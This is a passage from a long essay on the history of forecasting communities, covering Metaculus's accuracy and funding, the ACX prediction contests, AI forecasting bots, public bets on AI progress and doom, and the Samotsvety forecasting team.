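The crowd did worse on questions where its forecast changed a lot, probably because those questions were harder. Larger numbers of forecasters were only weakly associated with better scores. The crowd's worst miss at settlement was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default. The FTX Future Fund, which gave money to many effective altruist projects, had granted Metaculus $20,000 about three weeks before the exchange went bankrupt. One question isn't enough to show that a shared blind spot caused the miss.

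Metaculus has the least evidence of its accuracy on the distant future, which was the founders' first interest. By March 2023 it had 5,335 ordinary questions, with an average of almost 28 years from opening to expected settlement, while the average Good Judgment question stayed open for 102 days. A few very distant questions raise the 28-year average. Only eight settled questions had a forecast from five years earlier, and on those the community did worse than someone who always said 50%. Its record on AI questions was also much weaker than its general record.

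### How rationalists and effective altruists joined

No published survey seems to have measured what share of Metaculus users read LessWrong or consider themselves effective altruists. The evidence is indirect and comes from publicity, contests, individual users and grants.

Within two years of the launch, Aguirre was discussing forecasting with prominent rationalists. In July 2017 he spoke with Andrew Critch in Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Critch was on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and, according to the episode notes, had co-founded CFAR. The next year Aguirre appeared on *Rationally Speaking*, in *Anthony Aguirre on "Predicting the future of science and tech, with Metaculus"* (2018). Its host, Julia Galef, had also co-founded CFAR, according to Wiblin (2017),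 in *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*. Both conversations presented the site to listeners who already liked stating beliefs as percentages, though we can't tell from the episodes how many signed up.

Metaculus later advertised to the same audience directly. When it replaced its points system in 2023, it posted *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard & Medals* on LessWrong. Many of its contest and tournament announcements also appear on the Effective Altruism Forum.

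The best-documented link is a yearly contest with Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog. All entrants answer the same questions, so readers can compare their scores, which they couldn't do with bloggers' own yearly lists. According to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the blog's readers supplied all the questions for 2026, which covered American politics, AI, international affairs and culture. The organisers ranked entrants on their forecasts as of 17 January. Later changes affected only the site's general leaderboards, so the contest rewarded forecasting a year ahead rather than following the news most closely.

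The 2025 contest had 2,975 participants, more than the Good Judgment Project had in its first year. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* announced in 2026 that the winner was Peter Wildeford, a leader at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation. He usually finishes in the top 20 or so, which is better evidence of skill than winning once, since luck plays a large part in a single year's ranking of thousands of people. Greenberg's podcast *Clearer Thinking* had already introduced him as one of the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus. Alexander did not know the next four people, so some good forecasters came from outside his circle. Each of the five won about $100, too little to make anyone distort their forecasts, though some might do it for the title.

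According to the EA Forum's wiki, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by August 2022. Nearly all of this arrived in 2021 and 2022, when the site was about six years old and already had an active community, so effective altruists paid for its expansion but did not create it.

Some effective altruists have since questioned whether forecasting deserves charitable money. They suspect that it appeals to the movement partly because many members have technical backgrounds and like games. Others reply that the movement's interest in forecasting is older than any site with a leaderboard. Both may be right. Metaculus may have grown because it gave people who already admired forecasting a well-run place to do it, with questions on the subjects they worried about. By March 2023, 199 Metaculus questions carried the AI label and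 drew an average of 105 forecasters each, compared with 88 for all questions.

### The contrast with Good Judgment Open

GJ Open, the other large public site that asked for probabilities, came out of the intelligence agencies' tournament. People who make about 100 forecasts there can qualify as superforecasters. The Metaculus equivalent is its Pro Forecasters, whom it pays for some projects. It picks them mostly from its leaderboards, and candidates must have forecast on at least 75 settled questions, have a year's experience and have a history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

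Good Judgment and Metaculus share some of their best forecasters. In *About*, the profile page of the newsletter *Telling the Future*, deneufville says he qualified as a superforecaster in 2014 in the intelligence agencies' tournament and now forecasts professionally for both. He had also studied threats to civilisation at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and that subject is much closer to Metaculus's questions than to the agencies'. The two sites' mid-ranked forecasters probably differ more, since Good Judgment grew out of geopolitics and Metaculus lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. Nobody seems to have compared their members directly.

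### Metaculus in 2026

Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in 2022, the year it announced its millionth forecast. In February 2026 it launched FutureEval, a benchmark that compares AI systems with its community and its Pro Forecasters on real questions and offers $175,000 a year in prizes for bots. Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake the community by April 2026 and the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

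Bots came 9th and 11th in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The newspaper cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts over several years.

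In November, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander went further and wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He also wrote that sites like Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, while an AI forecaster can answer any question a user types. Metaculus now offers such a service, called Autocast. In December, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Metaculus's director of product showed it in a livestream with Hanania, and they asked it about a war between the United States and China and about AI killing most of humanity.

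Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces the fifth contest that Metaculus will have hosted for the blog. The contest offers $10,000 to forecasters, including AI agents, and $3,000 to the ten people who contribute most to its roughly 35 questions. Metaculus will publish its own AI forecast on every question. The site leaves bots out of the community forecast by default, but many people now use AI to research their answers, so the community forecast no longer shows what people would predict unaided.

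## Public bets on AI and the demand for a track record, 2008 to 2026

Forecasters on Metaculus lose points when they are wrong. Rationalists also had an older custom of asking people to bet on their claims. LessWrong keeps a register of its members' bets, and the first one about AI dates from 2008. A commenter called Unknown had predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and that the world wouldn't end, adding that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky took $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true.

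Readers treated an offer to bet as a test of sincerity because a bettor who exaggerates stands to lose money, unlike someone who exaggerates in conversation. Someone who claims to be 90% sure and then refuses even odds may not believe the figure. But people also refuse because they are short of cash or don't trust the other side to pay, and bets on AI give them more reasons of this kind than most bets do.

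### What the odds reveal

Suppose one person gives an event a 16% chance and another gives it 8%. They can agree to bet at 12%, halfway between. The one who thinks the event likelier stakes $12, the other stakes $88, and the winner takes everything. Their expected gains, each worked out with the bettor's own probability, are

$$0.16 \times 88 - 0.84 \times 12 = 4$$
$$0.92 \times 12 - 0.08 \times 88 = 4.$$

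Both expect to gain $4, but one person's gain is always the other's loss, so at least one of them is wrong about the chance. An observer who sees only the stakes learns that one bettor puts the chance above 12% and the other puts it below. The stakes give only a bound on each belief, which can be very loose when the odds are lopsided.

### The Olympiad bet

The best-known AI bet between two rationalists used almost exactly the same numbers, but no money. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed about whether AI would advance steadily or in sudden leaps. In November 2021 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school pupils, as the subject of a bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance below 8% that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal,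 under the normal time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put it above 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

The winner would get credit as a forecaster. Christiano measured it in bits, with one bit for each factor of two between the probabilities the two men had given to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he gave that outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

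So a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by only two to one. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to understand AI would put 67% on Yudkowsky after a medal, or 52% on Christiano without one. Yudkowsky would need about ten independent wins of this kind to reach odds of a thousand to one.

OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. But neither company's system solved the sixth problem. That failure was consistent with his sharper forecast, which gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

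One reader of the original post thought that even two to one was too generous, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed that people might reasonably not change their views much. He also wrote that the result would be weak evidence about their deeper disagreement, because few people had invested in theorem-proving software and a jump there wouldn't show that progress is jumpy in crowded fields. He still expected the result to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise to superhuman ability, from 30% to 50%.

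Yudkowsky and Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he couldn't find terms that would pay Yudkowsky much before the world ended. They chose the Olympiad because that bet would be easy to settle. Afterward, one reader admitted to losing track of what they had disagreed about.

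Even this bet had loose wording. Yudkowsky had at one point given a 16% chance that the capability would exist "by end of 2025", which would include an AI built after that summer's contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market that tracked the bet, Christiano called this the largest point of confusion. Traders there also argued over whether a new model solving the 2024 problems would count. The July results made it unnecessary to settle the dispute.

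### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 a post by an effective altruist gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the movement's leaders to sound an alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered with a wager of up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones:

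- a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test
- a score above 90%, without a calculator, on a set of competition problems called MATH
- a score above 80% on the hardest coding problems in a set called APPS
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run costing $1 billion or using more than 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations
- a robot that could reliably load and empty a dishwasher at about human speed
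- a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026, and offered a bet to 2030 at three to one in their favour.

Several readers objected that the odds didn't contradict the post. Anyone who took the longer bet had to believe that at least two milestones were more than 75% likely by 2030, while the post's author had given a 30% chance to something more drastic. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one. His critics answered that an AI could become dangerous by writing software long before any robot could stack plates. This was a reasonable objection to the robot and car milestones, but it applied less well to the maths and coding tests.

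Another objection was that a person who expects catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. One reader calculated that the longer bet tied up money for eight years for a 33% return, less than an index fund would be expected to earn. Besiroglu's partial remedy was a chain of two-year contracts, renewed until the final date, which would settle part of the bet earlier.

Two people accepted. A member called Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at once that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He could sincerely take it anyway, because at those odds he would come out ahead on average if his chance of winning was more than one in four.

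Within months a new system did far better on MATH than any earlier one, and Barnett downloaded the questions. He had relied on other people's descriptions of them as competition-level, but found that many were routine exercises. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly the break-even point for each. In a later retrospective he called the wager a bad bet even for someone with long timelines, and said he still trusted only the dishwashing milestone. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline.

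A reader asked why so few of the many LessWrong members with short timelines had taken such favourable terms, and wondered whether they believed what they said. Barnett, who had written the list of tests, thought that few people had noticed how easy the tests were, and he had not noticed either.

Losing the bet did not persuade him of the view he had bet against. He now expected AI to do very well on college exams by 2025, having earlier guessed 2030. But his median date for AI that would radically transform human life moved only from about 2070 to 2047, because he expected war, regulation and other delays. Although the bet was on whether AI would pass exams, the disagreement was mostly about what would follow if it did.

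### Exams and economic growth

Barnett switched sides for his next bet, this time backing AI. In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University known for winning nearly every public bet he makes, reported that ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm. He thought at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and saw no reason to exempt AI. *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan will grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on five of the six. Barnett paid his $500 stake in advance and may appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if the grading looks unfair.

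Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and equivalent to the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have been unsurprised by a C that year and a B in three years, and that relying on base rates had led him to the wrong prediction. He had worried that the model's training data might include his blog post. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a second trial on a new exam from autumn 2023, in which the model scored 74 out of 90 and an A required 50. Caplan didn't concede after the first trial, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was reducing the real value of what he might owe.

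Here the outside view failed in a way the Good Judgment Project's training hadn't prepared anyone for. The rule that new technologies usually disappoint works for most gadgets, but it misses every technology that doesn't disappoint, as a reader of Caplan's first post pointed out before GPT-4 came out.

Later bets moved from tests to the economy, which is closer to what people disagree about. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan, who judges the outcome, wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky is undecided about whether AI will make the world much richer or wreck it, and the terms let him bet on both.

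The largest stakes came in August 2026. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an agreement that three people reached on X with two sceptics. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

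The table leaves out interest. The break-even chance is the probability above which it pays to bet on the event.

| Bet | Staked on the event | Staked against it | Break-even chance | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of seven milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
| Two of seven milestones by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| AI gets As on Caplan's exams | $500 | $500 | 50% | Deadline January 2029 |
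| World output quadruples or halves by 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | Open |
| 15% growth in a year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% | Open |

MacAskill's side may think explosive growth unlikely. They need only put it above 20%, and Moll and Ho need only put it below.

### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on human extinction could never collect after winning, so the optimist has to pay first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control had ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

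Let $p$ be the chance that the world ends. Caplan gives up 100 now and gets 200 after 13 years with probability $1-p$. With no interest, he breaks even when

$$200(1-p) = 100, \quad \text{so } p = 50\%.$$

But he could have invested the money. At 2% a year above inflation, 100 becomes about 129 in 13 years, and

$$200(1-p) = 129, \quad \text{so } p \approx 35\%.$$

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, $100 would grow to $200 without any bet, so the break-even chance of the world ending falls to zero. This is why Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. His willingness to pay shows only that he thought the end of the world was less than about 35% likely. He said separately that he thought the idea was absurd.

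Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even less informative. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one that the Go program AlphaGo wouldn't beat the champion Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky proposed, half as a joke, to put Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. He warned readers that he wasn't expressing a strong view about dates.

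The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same comments how this differed from a loan. It differs little, except that the bet is also a public commitment. Neither would be repaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation does better with a loan, however likely she thinks doom is.

A bigger bet in 2024 was explicitly meant to attract publicity. Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, had said that AGI was zero to five years away and would bring doom with about 90% probability. Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who puts the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million, gave PauseAI €10,000. Colbourn owes him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) estimated that shares would return 5% a year, so he needed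 at least a 60% chance of being paid to break even. He expected to receive about 90% of the money's value. Because he put the extinction risk so low, nearly all the remaining doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay.

Commenters told Colbourn that he could have borrowed more cheaply. He replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan, and that his main aim was to show he meant it. One reader objected that bets made for publicity reveal less about what the bettor believes. Others offered to bet against him too, and wanted security. Colbourn had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract against a house.

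Colbourn later accepted Caplan's terms as well. Caplan paid him $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030 (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling his money in under four years would be a return of about 19% a year or more, far better than Caplan got in 2017. Caplan thought it telling that he had never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 60% sees a 40% chance of having to repay, and may prefer working to reduce the risk over going on a spending spree.

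*Bets on an Extreme Future*, a LessWrong post, suggests betting on nearer events instead, such as how much money AI safety research will get or whether Congress will discuss an "intelligence explosion". People can collect on those bets, but two people who agree about future funding may still disagree about whether AI will cause an apocalypse.

### Manifold

The market on the Olympiad bet ran on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency called mana. Its founders, Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett, got an early grant from Astral Codex Ten Grants, the programme through which Scott Alexander funds small projects. Anyone can open a market on anything, so the site suits private bets. When Christiano posted his terms, Chen opened a market on them. A later market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, at one point gave Barnett and Besiroglu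 an 8% chance of winning.

Chen also translated the Olympiad bet into mana. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with twice Christiano's balance. If none does, Christiano ends with about 8% more than Yudkowsky. After many bets, people could use the balances to judge how seriously to take each person, which is the same idea as Christiano's bits.

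Play money avoids legal problems and most hard feelings, but traders still have to wait for a market to settle. One trader thought the early Olympiad price of 58% was far too high, traded it down to 40%, and complained that the mana would stay locked up for years. Chen agreed that traders do better on questions that settle soon. He listed possible fixes, including small interest-free loans, loans against long-term bets, and a fee on idle balances. Without such a fix, the price of a long-term market can stay wrong because nobody gains enough by correcting it.

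### Who bets, and who decides who won

Scott Alexander learned how hard it is to agree on who has won a bet. In June 2022 he bet that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly for at least three of five prompts. That September he announced that Google's Imagen had done it, but the evaluators accepted only one of the five from the same pictures. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives their reasons: the llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and the basketball was more orange than red. Newer systems also failed in January 2024. Alexander (2025) reports that ChatGPT finally passed just before the deadline.

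Neutral judges settled that bet, but other bettors wrote down their terms and still couldn't settle the outcome. *A list of all my bets*, on the blog Nintil, includes the blogger's $100 bet against the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that no program would beat professional StarCraft players in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two of them, but it may have won by issuing commands faster than a human can. The blogger had assumed a fair match, so he marked the result "Unclear". Some bettors learned to name a judge in advance. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar that named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as the judge.

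Most of the stakes were small. One of Caplan's readers complained that $100 over 13 years is nothing to a successful author, and a stake that small can't show how strongly anyone believes anything. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, which makes sense only if the probability of that is above about 91%. Some people have staked far more in other ways. The bet's writer had left a well-paid job in machine learning three years earlier to work on AI safety, and counted the lost income as a bet.

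The bettors are also an odd sample, including people with money to spare, people who enjoy betting, and people with a cause to advertise. Whoever proposes a bet picks the subject and the odds, then waits for someone to accept. Another of Caplan's readers remarked that he could bet ten Austrian-school economists that the dollar wouldn't collapse, win every time, and prove nothing. A third thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

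People also confuse winning a bet with gaining status. After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that such bets end up being about who has gained status over whom. Some readers of Caplan (2016) called this sour grapes. One observed that a person who accepts long odds that need only a 9% chance of winning to be justified should expect to lose about nine times in ten, and can shrug off a loss. That is correct, but audiences seldom judge bets this way.

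### The dispute over unrecorded foresight

In 2022, LessWrong users argued about what would show that someone forecasts AI well, since a few won bets can't. In May the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved much earlier, and Yudkowsky took this as forecasters there coming round to his view. Jotto999 objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), comparing him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when, and takes credit for every fall in the market. Jotto999 argued that forecasters who want prestige must register predictions in advance, word them so that people agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. He also told Yudkowsky on Twitter to open a Metaculus account and promised to back down if Yudkowsky beat the crowd by a wide margin.

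Yudkowsky's defenders thought the charge was unfair. They said he had claimed only that Metaculus was wrong about one unusually hard question, not that he was a better forecaster in general. A physicist might reasonably make the same claim about a question in physics. He had also said publicly in December 2021 that he expected AGI well before 2050. One defender argued that people do most of their thinking by checking ideas against what they already know, and that trusting only registered predictions would discard nearly all of that thinking. Others noted that a high rank on Metaculus takes a great deal of time and earns only points.

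They also accused Jotto999 of a double standard. When another critic collected Yudkowsky's old informal predictions and judged them poor, Jotto999 shared the article, although those predictions would also have failed his own tests.

Christiano sided with the critics. He said Yudkowsky kept implying that he foresaw AI better than others and used this to dismiss their methods, yet almost always refused to make concrete predictions. He argued that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name a better one and be willing to compare the two. He mentioned some of his own forecasts that had turned out well, such as his 2013 expectation that programs would soon beat the best Go players, but said nobody should find them very convincing because he hadn't published them as predictions.

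The quarrel came partly from the disagreement about AI itself. Christiano thinks progress follows trends, so he ought to be able to predict next year's systems. Yudkowsky thinks AI is one surprise after another, so nobody, including him, should expect to predict the small steps well. A defender suggested testing this by picking 50 tasks, having everyone forecast how AI will do on them over five years, and seeing whether the forecasts turn out as bad as Yudkowsky's view implies. Yudkowsky could then be scored on his claim that the future is hard to predict.

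The critics were right to deny credit for the forecast. "Well before 2050" was on record, but it gave no probability for each date, and a change in a crowd's median doesn't prove anyone right. The defenders were also right that a person can hold a sensible view about AGI without a leaderboard rank. No winner of an AI bet had met Jotto999's last requirement, enough forecasts to rule out luck, and Yudkowsky's win on the Olympiad medal provided one bit of evidence.

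## How hobby forecasters formed AI forecasting groups, 2019 to 2025

A few amateurs did have the kind of long, scored records Jotto999 asked for, but in politics and technology policy, where most questions settle within a year. Between 2019 and 2025 several of them began to publish forecasts about AI, and some later did so professionally. Kokotajlo, by contrast, was already studying AI when he reviewed the Good Judgment Project's findings for AI Impacts in 2019. A year later he helped organise a public comparison of AGI forecasts on LessWrong.

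### The 2020 timelines thread

In August 2020, Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace opened *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, where every answer had to be a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Amanda Ngo worked at Ought, which wanted to use machine learning to help people reason and had built Elicit, a tool for drawing probability distributions. A member typed a belief such as "50% before 2050", and Elicit drew a curve from 2021 to 2100, with the remaining probability going to later dates and "never". Anyone could lay one person's curve over another's. This showed disagreements that a single date would have hidden, since two people who both name 2045 may differ widely about the next five years.

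Fourteen people posted forecasts. Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, gave a 3/4 chance that scaling up existing methods would produce a language model with human-level ability, a 2/3 chance that developers could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could then get the system to act in the world. This gives

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

for AGI from existing techniques, with a median date of 2029. He spread 60% evenly over the rest of the century, in case AGI needed new breakthroughs, and left 15% for after 2100. He had first left only 5%, but changed it after feedback from another researcher, Adam Gleave.

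Another member started from the outside view. Suppose AI research has lasted $t$ years, and today falls a fraction $f$ of the way along its path to AGI. The time left is

$$t \times \frac{1-f}{f}.$$

If $f$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, there is a 50% chance that the remaining time is no longer than the time already past. The field began at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, 64 years before the forecast, so the rule gives a median of 2084 and a 25% chance of AGI by 2041. One commenter pointed out that this rule makes AGI likelier in the next three months than in any later three months, although everyone had good evidence that it was not about to happen. Another suggested counting researchers' working years instead of calendar years, which would bring the date much closer because most AI research had taken place in the previous decade. The rule's answer therefore depends heavily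 on what the forecaster counts.

Tim Dettmers, who worked on very large language models, thought AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers because chips would soon reach limits on heat, size and communication speed. He gave AGI some chance of arriving through quantum computers around 2035 to 2037 and zero probability afterwards, until a friend advised him to move the remaining probability to "after 2100". A critic replied that signals between neurons are so slow that a computer could be the size of the Moon and still keep pace with a brain before the speed of light became a problem.

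Kokotajlo seems to have forecast the earliest date, since another member used his answer to mark the earliest plausible one. He thought that if a 100,000-fold increase in computing power would be enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. One reader wanted to bet against this. A year later his median was 2030, and he put somewhat less probability on the years up to 2025, because that much computing power would require new chip factories.

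The organisers combined the forecasts, weighting each by the votes its comment had received, and got a median of 20 June 2047. Votes measure what readers liked, but nobody in the thread had a record of forecasting AGI that could have served as a better weight. In *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, Ngo said she was sharing the figures mostly for curiosity's sake, because people had used different definitions of AGI. She thought the vagueness was useful because it brought out disagreements about what the term meant, but one reader replied that the vagueness made the numbers meaningless. AGI could mean a system that could replace most menial jobs half the time, or one that could do everything a human can without special training.

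Ngo's colleagues also wrote code for mixing people's curves. When they replaced Perez's even spread over the century with the curve of the member datscilly, Perez's median moved from 2046 to 2040, though his views on existing techniques hadn't changed. Perez and Pace both revised their forecasts during the discussion. Readers could use the thread to compare LessWrong members' beliefs, but not to tell whose were accurate.

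### Foretell and its scoreboard

In June 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a site where forecasters could build a track record. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) asked what technology and security would look like in 2025, and proposed to approach this through forecasts of nearer events. The plan resembles Tetlock's suggestion of replacing one distant question with a cluster of precise ones. CSET's *Future Indices* justified the approach by noting that some experts expected China to rise, others expected its Communist Party to collapse, and others expected a cold war, and that it was hard to tell what evidence would count for or against any of these predictions.

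Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland forecast there as a team and took the name Samotsvety, which is also the name of a Soviet band. Yagudin later co-wrote the Arb Research review of superforecasters and intelligence analysts, and Sempere co-wrote the paper on how platforms reward distorted probabilities. Lifland had studied ways of fooling AI systems in his last year of college and then worked at Ought.

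By November 2020 more than 500 people had scores on Foretell's first 20 questions. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) asked some of the top 1–2% how they worked. They began with a question's general features, such as how often similar events happen, an approach taught in the Good Judgment Project's training. She noted that Sempere, one of the best, met regularly with his two teammates to look at questions from different angles.

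Foretell ranked people by a relative score. GJ Open, which uses one too, compares it to golf. The median forecaster's score is par, and a negative number means the forecaster did better. On a single question,

$$\text{relative score} = \text{own Brier score} - \text{median Brier score}.$$

If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, her two-sided Brier score is 0.08. If the median score is 0.32, her relative score is −0.24. On a second question she scores 0.18 against a median of 0.08, so her relative score is +0.10 and her total is −0.14. Subtracting the median partly corrects for difficulty, because a hard question raises everyone's score.

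Samotsvety has published its totals. The 2021 figures differ between an older copy of its record and the current one, probably because more of that season's questions had resolved. In the table, lower numbers are better. The site listed the "pro" forecasters as a separate group.

| Season | Samotsvety | Next-best team | Pro forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given |
| 2021, as recorded in 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |
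| 2021, current record | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The totals must be sums over many questions, because a Brier score can't go above 2 and an average gap therefore couldn't be −2.43. A team that beats the median can improve its total just by answering more questions, and a team that answers few will stay near zero. The second team's −0.062 in 2020 might reflect poor forecasts or few answered questions.

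Samotsvety and Scott Alexander both described the group's 2021 result as about twice as good as the next team's. The group beat the median forecaster by about twice as much as the next team did, but it did not make half the errors. On the older figures, if the median forecaster's errors had totaled 10 points, Samotsvety's would have totaled about 7.6 and the next team's about 9.0, a gap of some 16%. That would still be a large lead among people who were all trying to win, and the group held it for two seasons.

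By 2022 Samotsvety's members held the top four places on the site's all-time list, partly through recruitment. Molly Hickman, who was in second place that September, had made her name on the site but was not one of the group's original three members. Jason Matheny, who funded forecasting research at IARPA and now runs the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, praised the group's accuracy and its commitment to scoring itself. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes him as calling such a commitment "really rare institutionally".

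In January 2022, Foretell joined INFER, a programme at a US government-funded laboratory at the University of Maryland (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). RAND began taking part in INFER in February 2024 and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). The initiative has since closed, but RAND keeps a read-only archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with 298 scored questions.

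### Who belonged to Samotsvety

Lifland wrote that the founders invited people with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from GJ Open, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. They also added some strong forecasters through friends, which tilted the group towards effective altruism.

Samotsvety lists 16 members, eight of whom have Good Judgment's superforecaster title: Jonathan Mann, Juan Cambeiro, Sam Glover, Gregory Lewis, Jared Leibowich, Tolga Bilge, Vidur Kapur and a member who goes by belikewater. None of the three founders has the title on that list, although Alexander has called Lifland a superforecaster. Lifland's record on Foretell is probably better evidence of skill than the title would be, but the record and the title come from different contests.

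The members' raw scores on GJ Open are also misleading because their questions differed in difficulty. Kapur's Brier score was 0.276, worse than Lifland's 0.230, but Kapur answered harder questions, on which the median forecaster scored 0.372, against 0.301 on Lifland's. Kapur's error was 26% below the median, and Lifland's was 24% below.

### From nuclear war to AI

The group's first work for clients had little to do with advanced AI. In October 2021 the three founders wrote a report on prediction markets for Upstart, a lending company. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters published an estimate that a person in London had a 24 in a million chance of being killed by a nuclear explosion within a month, with a range of 7 to 61. The estimate addressed whether people should leave major cities, and it brought the group press coverage. One large bet that Russia would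 invade also put the group fourth on the leaderboard of a real-money betting site in September 2022.

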